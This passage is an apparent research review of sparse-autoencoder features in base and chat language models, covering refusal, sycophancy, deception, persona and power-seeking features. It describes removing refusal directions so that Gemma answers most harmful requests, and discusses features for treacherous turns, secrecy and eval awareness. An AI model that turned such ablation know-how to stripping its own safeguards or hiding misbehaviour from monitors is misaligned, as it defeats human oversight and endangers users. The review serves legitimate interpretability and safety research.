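The best length for a feature that contributes $a$ is $n = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature that contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets the lengths 0.8 and 0. The crosscoder then records the feature as absent from the base model, even though the base model represents it weakly.

A crosscoder can also split one concept into two features, one with a direction only in the base model and the other with a direction only in the chat model. If the two always fire together, they incur the same penalty as a single feature with a direction in each model, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

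To detect both errors, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature they could find in the base model after all. They took the feature's chat direction, found the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fitted each model, and computed

$$\nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

A value near 0 means the feature is really missing from the base model, and a value near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. This was measured once for what the crosscoder reconstructed and once for what it left out.

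The original method labelled 3,176 features as chat-only in a crosscoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, but most of them failed this test. When Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize length, most of the chat-only features passed. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

Several of the features that passed concern harm. Feature 70149 had an activation of 75.8 when a user asked how to build a bomb and zero when a user expressed dislike of French people. Feature 20384 had an activation of 47.9 for the remark about French people and zero for the bomb request. Other features responded to users stating false information or asking about Gemma's own feelings. The results for features 70149 and 20384 suggest that chat training gives Gemma separate reactions to dangerous requests and to prejudice, but two sentences can't establish how either feature responds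 to a history of bombing or a report about racism.

As a group, the chat-specific features affect the chat model's predictions. Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations at layer 13 and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. In the opening words of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while the less specific half closed 6%. Over whole replies, even all of the crosscoder's features together closed only 59% of the gap, so the crosscoder doesn't capture some of what chat training changes.

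About 40% of the chat-only features fire mostly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so they may not be new concepts. Even if a base model detects danger at the word "bomb", it is unlikely to start forming a response at a marker a few tokens later, because it hasn't learned what the marker means. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that now becomes active in a different place.

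### Old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues argue for the latter explanation, which they call feature drift. They ran base and chat models on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, those with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. If a base-trained dictionary worked on chat models only because the two models were nearly the same, it should have done badly on these tokens.

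The dictionary did better than that would predict. Its error on the chat model's vector was between 0.3 and 0.7 of the squared distance between the two models' vectors, so it captured part of what had changed, but it used different features to do so. The overlap, measured as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each token has 100 active features in these dictionaries, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

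The remaining error is too large to ignore and could come from directions that exist only in the chat model. Some of the turnover in the top 100 may be weak features that a small change moves in or out. For a stronger test, Galichin and colleagues examined refusal, which the base model does not do.

They computed the refusal direction for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from harmful and harmless instructions. Then they ran the same instructions through the base and chat models and, for each model, ranked the features of the base-trained dictionary by how much more active they were on the harmful instructions. Finally, they combined the top features from each ranking to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, using only positive weights.

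| Number of features combined | Cosine with the refusal direction, features picked with the chat model | Cosine with the refusal direction, features picked with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five of the 64 features were on both lists. Harmful requests therefore activate largely different features in the two models, but the base-trained dictionary contains both sets.

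A cosine of 0.51 is a partial match, accounting for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). It is still well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{64/2304} \approx 0.17$, and less if the weights must be positive.

The approximation also worked in interventions on the chat model. Removing it from the model's activations while the model answered harmful requests lowered the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the true refusal direction. Adding it made Gemma refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The version built from the base model's list had much weaker effects. Removing it left about 70% of replies safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

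This is good evidence that much of Gemma's refusal uses directions that a dictionary can learn from the base model alone. The other three-quarters of the refusal direction could still include something new. The crosscoder results for the same model are more consistent with this than they may seem, because a feature can be specific to the chat model in the sense that the base model never activates it on a harmful request, even though the base model already used its direction for something else.

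Neuronpedia's labels for most Gemma Scope features describe the passages that activate them in the base model. If a feature fires on different texts after chat training, its label may be wrong for the chat model. Researchers looking for refusal features also need to run the chat model on the requests, because the features most active in the base model on the same requests are mostly not the ones they are looking for.

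### The training text decides which harm features appear

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up by the researchers who compared Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, examines whether a dictionary's training text matters more than the model it was trained on. They trained two dictionaries on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens, one using web text and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real conversations that Goodfire also used.

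The chat-text dictionary explained 81.2% of the variance on conversations, moderately more than the web-text dictionary's 75.4%. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, which a single feature from the chat-text dictionary approximated better than 32 features from the web-text one.

That feature fires on the markers at the end of harmful requests, just before Qwen refuses. Removing its direction from the model made Qwen refuse fewer of 100 harmful instructions, with a slightly stronger effect than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest feature in the web-text dictionary fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they occur in the request. The researchers describe it as a coarser feature for "referring to harm".

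Their explanation is that web pages often mention harm but rarely show someone asking for help with it and being refused. A wider dictionary might have room for such a rare feature, but they did not test this.

They then trained two more dictionaries on the Qwen base model, again one with web text and one with conversations. The base-model dictionary trained with conversations approximated the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained with only web text, so the text used to train a dictionary mattered more for finding refusal features than the choice of model.

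The result comes from one very small model, with a single dictionary for each combination, so part of the difference could be chance. Qwen may also be a favourable case. If the base version of Qwen 1.5 was trained on many conversations, as Galichin and colleagues say Qwen2.5 was, it may have learned something about refusals before its chat training.

Still, the finding counts against Gemma Scope's chat dictionaries, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on web documents inside chat markers, the same way the web-text dictionary for Qwen was trained. A researcher who switches from Gemma Scope's base dictionaries to its chat dictionaries gets ones trained on the chat model, but still on web text rather than conversations. The chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, which were trained on users' prompts and Gemma's own replies, should be a better source of refusal features. DeepMind's harmful-intent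 test suggests that training on conversations solves only part of the problem, since further training on chats closed about half of the gap to a linear probe.

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen report a similar pattern for persona features. They trained four dictionaries on layer 11 of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model and repeated their search for features that bad medical advice strengthens.

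| Training text of the dictionary | Features related to misalignment |
|---|---|
| Web text, chats and a little harmful training data | Found |
| Web text and chats | Found |
| Chats only | Found |
| Web text only | Substantially fewer |

All four dictionaries were trained on activations from the same chat model, so the difference must come from the training text, unless it is due to chance. Arditi and Chen described the comparison as initial work and were not very confident in it. They used only the automatic parts of their search and did not check by hand what the additional features represent.

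OpenAI's work on GPT-4o seems to contradict them. OpenAI trained its dictionary on the base model underlying GPT-4o because it expected the important features to have formed during pretraining. It used only pretraining text but still found the toxic persona feature. However, its dictionary had 16 times as many features as Arditi and Chen's and was trained on about 200 times as many tokens, or roughly 100 billion, a sample large enough to include many examples of even rare kinds of text. A small dictionary probably has to be trained on the right text to learn features that a very large one can learn from ordinary documents.

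This affects any comparison of harm features in base and chat dictionaries, and it is the weakness noted earlier in the comparison of moral foundations in base and chat Llama. To measure the effect of chat training, researchers would have to train dictionaries on both models with the same text, and train each one several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Which features persist

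Features for moral vocabulary, such as "cruel" or "unfair", probably persist, but no known study has tested this. A chat model has to read these words just as a base model does, and on web text the two models' activations were similar for more than four in five tokens. In an indirect check, a feature for Black patients from a dictionary for the base version of Gemma 2 2B still fired on "Black" and "African American" in the chat version. It would be easy to test moral vocabulary directly by running a few hundred sentences about ethics through both versions of Gemma 2 2B and comparing where feature 3614, for ethics and moral values, is active. The matching feature numbers in Gemma Scope 2 would make this test even easier for Gemma 3.

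Features for harmful topics persist at least in part. Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries trained on base models to find features tied to particular kinds of harmful request, and altering those features changed how readily the chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 refused. The feature for words such as "bomb" in Qwen also shows that web text is enough to learn a general feature for harm, although that dictionary was trained on the chat model. Nobody seems to have measured whether an individual feature, such as one for fraud, fires on the same passages before and after chat training. The feature might become stronger on requests for help with fraud and weaker on news reports about fraud, which would matter to anyone using it as a detector.

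Many of the directions involved in refusal persist in the chat model, but it uses them differently. A dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B contains features that can be combined to switch refusal off, yet most of them are inactive when the base model processes harmful requests. A researcher can therefore study refusal by applying a base-trained dictionary, preferably one trained on text that includes conversations, to the chat model's activations. If no single refusal feature turns up, the dictionary's training text is a likely reason. The evidence comes from two small models, and no one has repeated either experiment on a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

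Persona features persist in GPT-4o. A direction that OpenAI learned from the base model controlled how the chat model behaved after training on bad data. The helpful assistant's usual manner may also build on a kind of writing the model learned in pretraining, since the web documents that most strongly activate OpenAI's "assistant persona" feature are instructional explanations.

It is still unknown whether features from base models persist in chat models among open models. The villain and manipulation features in Llama and Qwen come from dictionaries trained on the chat models. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, but Gemma Scope has both base-trained and chat-trained dictionaries of the width they used, and their list of dictionaries does not show which kind they chose. The missing experiment is to run the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on stories about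 villains and see whether F87027, the evil persona feature, is active. If it is, the next step would be to turn it up in the base model and check whether the characters the model writes become crueller.

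## How the open findings compare with those of Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o are closed, so anyone who claims to have found "the same" feature in an open model has to rely on what Anthropic and OpenAI published. That material is mostly labels, example passages and samples of steered text.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated Anthropic's basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. To connect their results to Claude, they assumed a weak form of universality, the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architecture learn similar features. If a finding doesn't replicate, Anthropic's claim may be wrong, or Claude and Llama may differ. They also had trouble telling features on similar themes apart, so an open dictionary may contain several possible matches for one feature in a closed model.

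### Four grades of match

The evidence that an open feature matches a closed one comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- Label: the two features have similar short descriptions.
- Examples: similar passages activate both features most strongly.
- Steering: changing either feature has a similar effect on its model's output.
- Geometry: the two decoder directions correspond after a researcher has worked out how one model's activations map onto the other's.

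Features with similar labels can respond to different kinds of text. Claude's feature for influence and manipulation concerns winning people's favour. The top passages that Templeton and colleagues published for it include a question about staying on a boss's radar and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. Llama's feature 16205 also has a label about manipulation, but it concerns controlling people and responds to psychological abuse.

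Geometry needs a mapping because two models have no axes in common, and usually not even the same number of dimensions. A researcher would run the same texts through both models and fit a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$:

$$x^{\text{open}} \approx A\,x^{\text{closed}} + c$$

The closed feature's direction becomes $A\,d^{\text{closed}}$ in the open model, and its cosine with an open feature's direction measures how closely the two directions match. In a made-up example, $A$ swaps the first two dimensions and drops the third. A closed cruelty feature's direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) then becomes (0.8, 0.6), and its cosine with an open feature's direction of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

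Only the companies could do this for Claude or GPT-4o, because they have those models' activations and can also download Llama. They could instead publish a feature's activation on every token of a public text. Outsiders could then look for the open feature whose activations correlate best with it, without needing the closed model's weights.

A feature can earn a higher grade without earning a lower one. For example, the evil persona feature in Llama passes on examples and steering but nearly fails on its label, because one of its automatic labels is "don".

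### Sycophancy

Claude's feature for fawning praise is most active on dialogue that flatters the powerful, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". Researchers have looked for counterparts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with mixed results.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched Neuronpedia for "sycophantic" and took the 50 features with the closest labels in each of three chat models. The list for Qwen2.5 7B includes "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery". The list for Llama 3.1 8B includes "receiving compliments", but also "presidential" and "tragic". None of the labels listed for Gemma 2 9B mentions flattery.

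The researchers then followed these features while the models reasoned about questions for which a user or an authority had suggested an answer. The features' activity dropped sharply in the first half of the reasoning when a model moved away from the suggestion, and persisted or grew when it ended up agreeing. But many of the features concern respect, friendship or fans, and Feng and colleagues report no comparison with unrelated features. They also did not steer the models with these features, so the match with Claude is based only on the features' labels.

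Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, have better evidence from Goodfire's dictionary for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. They started with neutral answers to people who had described themselves and asked for an opinion. A model rewrote each answer three times to be more sycophantic, and three times in the opposite direction. The researchers kept the features whose average activation never fell as sycophancy rose:

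$$\bar a^{(0)} \le \bar a^{(1)} \le \bar a^{(2)} \le \bar a^{(3)}$$

Averages of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 would pass, while 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 would not. They kept features for the opposite behaviour in the same way.

This rule is lenient, because four different averages in random order would pass one time in 24. But the selected features seem related to sycophancy. Their combined activation correlated at 0.26 to 0.75 with five of seven traits such as overt flattery, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for random features.

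Two of the selected features are labelled as grandiose claims of authority in role-play and formal honorific greetings, which resemble Claude's courtly examples. Another is labelled as list markers in German and Russian, so a keyword search would have missed it.

Bohacek and colleagues then set sycophancy features to zero and measured how many of three signs of sycophancy appeared in answers to 50 prompts. The average share was 0.33, the same as with the best anti-sycophancy prompt and lower than the 0.43 for a dense steering vector. However, 0.33 was the best of ten settings, and the others ranged from 0.37 to 0.48. The main comparison also omits the unaltered model. The result partly matches Anthropic's work on steering, which made Claude more fawning with one feature, whereas here Llama became less sycophantic when a group of features was removed.

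The results for Gemma are weaker. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Gemma Scope features to detect sycophancy, then used its weights to choose about 3% of the neurons to retrain. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of sycophantic choices fell from 90% to 50% on philosophy questions, where 50% means no preference between the two answers, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. Choosing neurons with a classifier trained on raw activations gave similar results, and the study did not isolate a sycophancy feature.

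*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a failed attempt to rebuild a dense sycophancy vector from a few features. The full vector made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, endorse eating candy for every meal. With the version built from three features, the model said it agreed but then wrote that candy for every meal was a bad idea. One of the three features seemed to respond to multiple-choice answers, and another to repeated phrases. In Gemma and Gemma 2, no small combination of features reproduced the full vector's effect.

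The vector may be part of the difficulty. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to reduce sycophancy represented agreement in general. Steering with it lowered agreement with correct factual statements by 30% when the prompt was neutral, but by only 3% when the prompt was casual. Bohacek and colleagues' features could have the same flaw, and testing them on users who are right would show whether they do.

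### Power-seeking

Templeton and colleagues' features related to power-seeking include one for biding one's time, which is active on stories of delayed revenge, and one for treacherous turns, which is active on complaints about companies that change their behaviour once they dominate a market. Of these features, only the one for self-improving AI is active mostly on passages about machines.

The open counterparts are known mainly by their labels. When Feng and colleagues searched for "sycophantic", they also found features labelled "power struggles" in Qwen (feature 87264) and "themes related to manipulation and power dynamics" in Gemma 2 9B (feature 10058). Neuronpedia labels feature 7566 at layer 1 of Llama Scope as references to the concept of power. Because that layer is so early, the feature may respond to little more than the word "power". No known study has steered a model with any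 of these three features.

The manipulation feature in Llama and a villain feature in Gemma 2 can produce text about taking control, but only as a side effect of evoking a theme or a character.

Researchers could search for a power-seeking feature more directly by starting from a dense direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to compute one for Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The model answers 30 questions under an instruction to maximise its own influence and again under an instruction to defer to human oversight, and the contrast between the two conditions gives the direction. Researchers could then find the closest dictionary features, as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations, and steer with each one separately.

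### The ten concepts side by side

The table gives the highest grade that the published evidence supports for each concept.

| Concept | Closed report | Open counterpart | Grade reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful language | Claude: a hatred feature produced racist abuse | Llama 3.1 8B, 127533: fires before discriminatory quotations | Examples, in part | No published replies from steering with this feature |
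| Social bias | Claude: a gender-bias feature led to female pronouns for a nurse | Gemma 2 9B, 7624: gender dynamics and equity | Steering, in part | Both affect pronouns, but the Gemma feature reduced bias when pushed in either direction |
| Deception | Claude: an honesty feature produced an accurate answer | Llama 3.3 70B: several deception features | Steering, in part | They affected truthfulness on a quiz but rarely stopped lies in a game |
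| Secrecy | Claude: a secrecy feature led to a plan to lie | Gemma 2, 5665: secrecy in interactions | Label | No steering; it may respond to the game's subject |
| Manipulation | Claude: a feature for influencing people | Llama 3.1 8B, 16205: manipulation and abuse | Label | The top passages differ |
| Power-seeking | Claude: biding time, treacherous turns | Qwen2.5 7B, 87264; Gemma 2 9B, 10058 | Label | No steering with either feature |
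| Sycophancy | Claude: a praise feature produced lavish compliments | Llama 3.1 8B: a group of features | Steering, in part | Removing a group is a different test from turning up one feature |
| Dangerous or criminal content | Claude: a scam feature produced a scam email | Gemma 3: online scams and fraudulent emails | Examples | No published steering with the Gemma feature |
| Toxic persona | GPT-4o: feature #10 controlled misalignment | Gemma 3 27B, 16410; Llama 3.1 8B, 87027 | Steering | The Llama feature's effect was small |
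| Sarcasm | GPT-4o: sarcasm and satire features affected misalignment | Llama 3.1 8B, 77524; Qwen2.5 7B, 94077 | Steering | Open studies give one overall score, so the kinds of bad behaviour are hard to compare |

The match between the open findings and those of Anthropic and OpenAI does not extend to geometry for any concept. It is closest for the toxic persona, where both the examples and the steering results agree. OpenAI illustrated its feature with a war criminal, a scheming character from fan fiction and a misogynist, and the web pages that most activate Gemma's feature 16410 are largely about fictional villains.

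One of Anthropic's results on bias has no equivalent among the open findings. According to Ronge and his co-authors, Anthropic later found that turning up a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered Claude's score on a test of social bias. In the comparable experiment with Gemma Scope features, none of the five features labelled as fairness gave the best result.

### Different training runs find different features

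EleutherAI, an open research group, found that two Llama 3 8B dictionaries with different random starting weights shared only 30% of their features. It counted a feature as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that 42% of 32,768 features were shared on Pythia 160M, a small model; an earlier post gave 53%.

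Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the closest match in the other run represented something else. Even with nine runs to compare, about 35% of the features in a run's dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Failing to find one of Claude's features in a single open dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the open model lacks it. If each dictionary had a 30% chance of containing the feature, five independent dictionaries would all miss it with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. Gemma Scope's dictionaries aren't independent, because Google DeepMind started all of them from the same random seed. Finding a feature in several of them is therefore also weaker evidence than finding it in several independent dictionaries.

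Because the features a dictionary learns depend on its random seed, matches between separately trained dictionaries are more convincing. Villain features appeared in the separately trained dictionaries of OpenAI, Arditi and Chen, and Google DeepMind, which would be unlikely if these features were an accident of one training run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one dictionary had a counterpart in about 75% of the others, but most features recurred in nearly all of them or in almost none. Recurring features mattered far more to the model's predictions. Automatic labels for the other features often described surface patterns, and 38.9% of these labels included the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for recurring features.

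A broad feature such as a villain persona should therefore be more likely to recur than one for a spelling pattern, although GPT-2 is a small, old model and the overlap in Llama was much lower. The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed. One run might divide such a region into bullying and torture, and another into cruelty to people and cruelty to animals. Researchers who compared single features would then think that a dictionary lacked something it represented with different features. They could avoid this mistake by comparing groups of features.

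### Good labels from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to predict which marked tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

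An untrained network with random weights still gives a word a recognisable vector each time it appears, and that may be enough for a dictionary to learn a feature for the word. The features from random networks did tend to fire on one or a few tokens. Features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers than in earlier ones in trained networks, but not in random ones.

A shared label with a high score is therefore poor evidence of replication, especially for a single word such as "cruel". Two dictionaries could both contain a feature for "cruel" because the word exists in English, whatever the models have learned about cruelty. This objection applies less to features for situations, and hardly at all to successful steering, since a random network cannot write a coherent reply to steer.

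The relations between features seem to distinguish trained from random networks better than the features' labels do, which is a reason to give those relations more weight. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared them on 40,000 tokens of text. Dictionaries from a trained and a randomised Pythia 70M had very little similarity, while dictionaries trained separately on the trained model were more alike.

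### Features that transfer between models

Other experiments support the assumption that different models have similar features. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted the kind of mapping described above between language models of different sizes and used it to transfer a small model's dictionary to a larger one. Training the larger model's dictionary from this starting point took up to 50% less compute. Classifiers and steering vectors also worked after the transfer, but features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for text structure.

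*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes transferring persona vectors between models with different architectures, using a single dictionary learned from both. A vector for a sycophantic persona produced flattery and excessive agreement in both models. But the closest single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the vector, so that feature accounts for about 14% of the vector's squared length ($0.38^2 \approx 0.14$). The vector for an evil persona also combined features for violence, manipulation and prompts that try to subvert the model.

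These results make it more plausible that Llama or Gemma represents most of what Anthropic found in Claude. They do not identify the matching feature in a particular dictionary, and there may not be a single match, because a concept that is one feature in Claude's dictionary could be a combination of several in Llama's. That would be consistent with the group of sycophancy features that Bohacek and colleagues found.

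### Differences in scale and training text

Of the 34 million features in Claude's largest dictionary, 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so still outnumber the features in a 128K Llama dictionary by about 90 to 1.

The number of each published Claude feature begins with a label for the dictionary it came from. The features for fawning praise, secrecy and honesty came from the dictionary with a million features. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 include dictionaries of that width for a few layers, so width would not easily explain a failure to find a praise feature in them. Most published searches, however, used much narrower dictionaries. The features for treacherous turns, biding time, biological weapons and scam emails came from Claude's largest dictionary, and no public dictionary is comparably wide. Width could more easily explain failures to find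 these features, although Anthropic did not report whether its smaller dictionaries also contained them.

Training text could explain other failures. Many of the top examples for Claude's flattery, sarcasm and treachery features look like film dialogue or online forum comments. He and colleagues trained their Qwen3 dictionaries on educational web pages, which probably contain less of both, so the absence of a flattery feature there would be unsurprising. Goodfire's filtering and a lack of conversations in other training text could also explain some missing harm and refusal features.

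The size of the language model may affect how well steering works. *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* describes an attempt to turn down a feature for murder in Gemma 3 27B. No strength tried brought murder rates close to zero without many broken replies. Replies stayed much more coherent in similar experiments with Goodfire's dictionary for a 70B Llama model, and the post attributes the difference to model size. But the two models also have different dictionaries, and Llama 3.3 70B became incoherent too when DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down three deception features at once.
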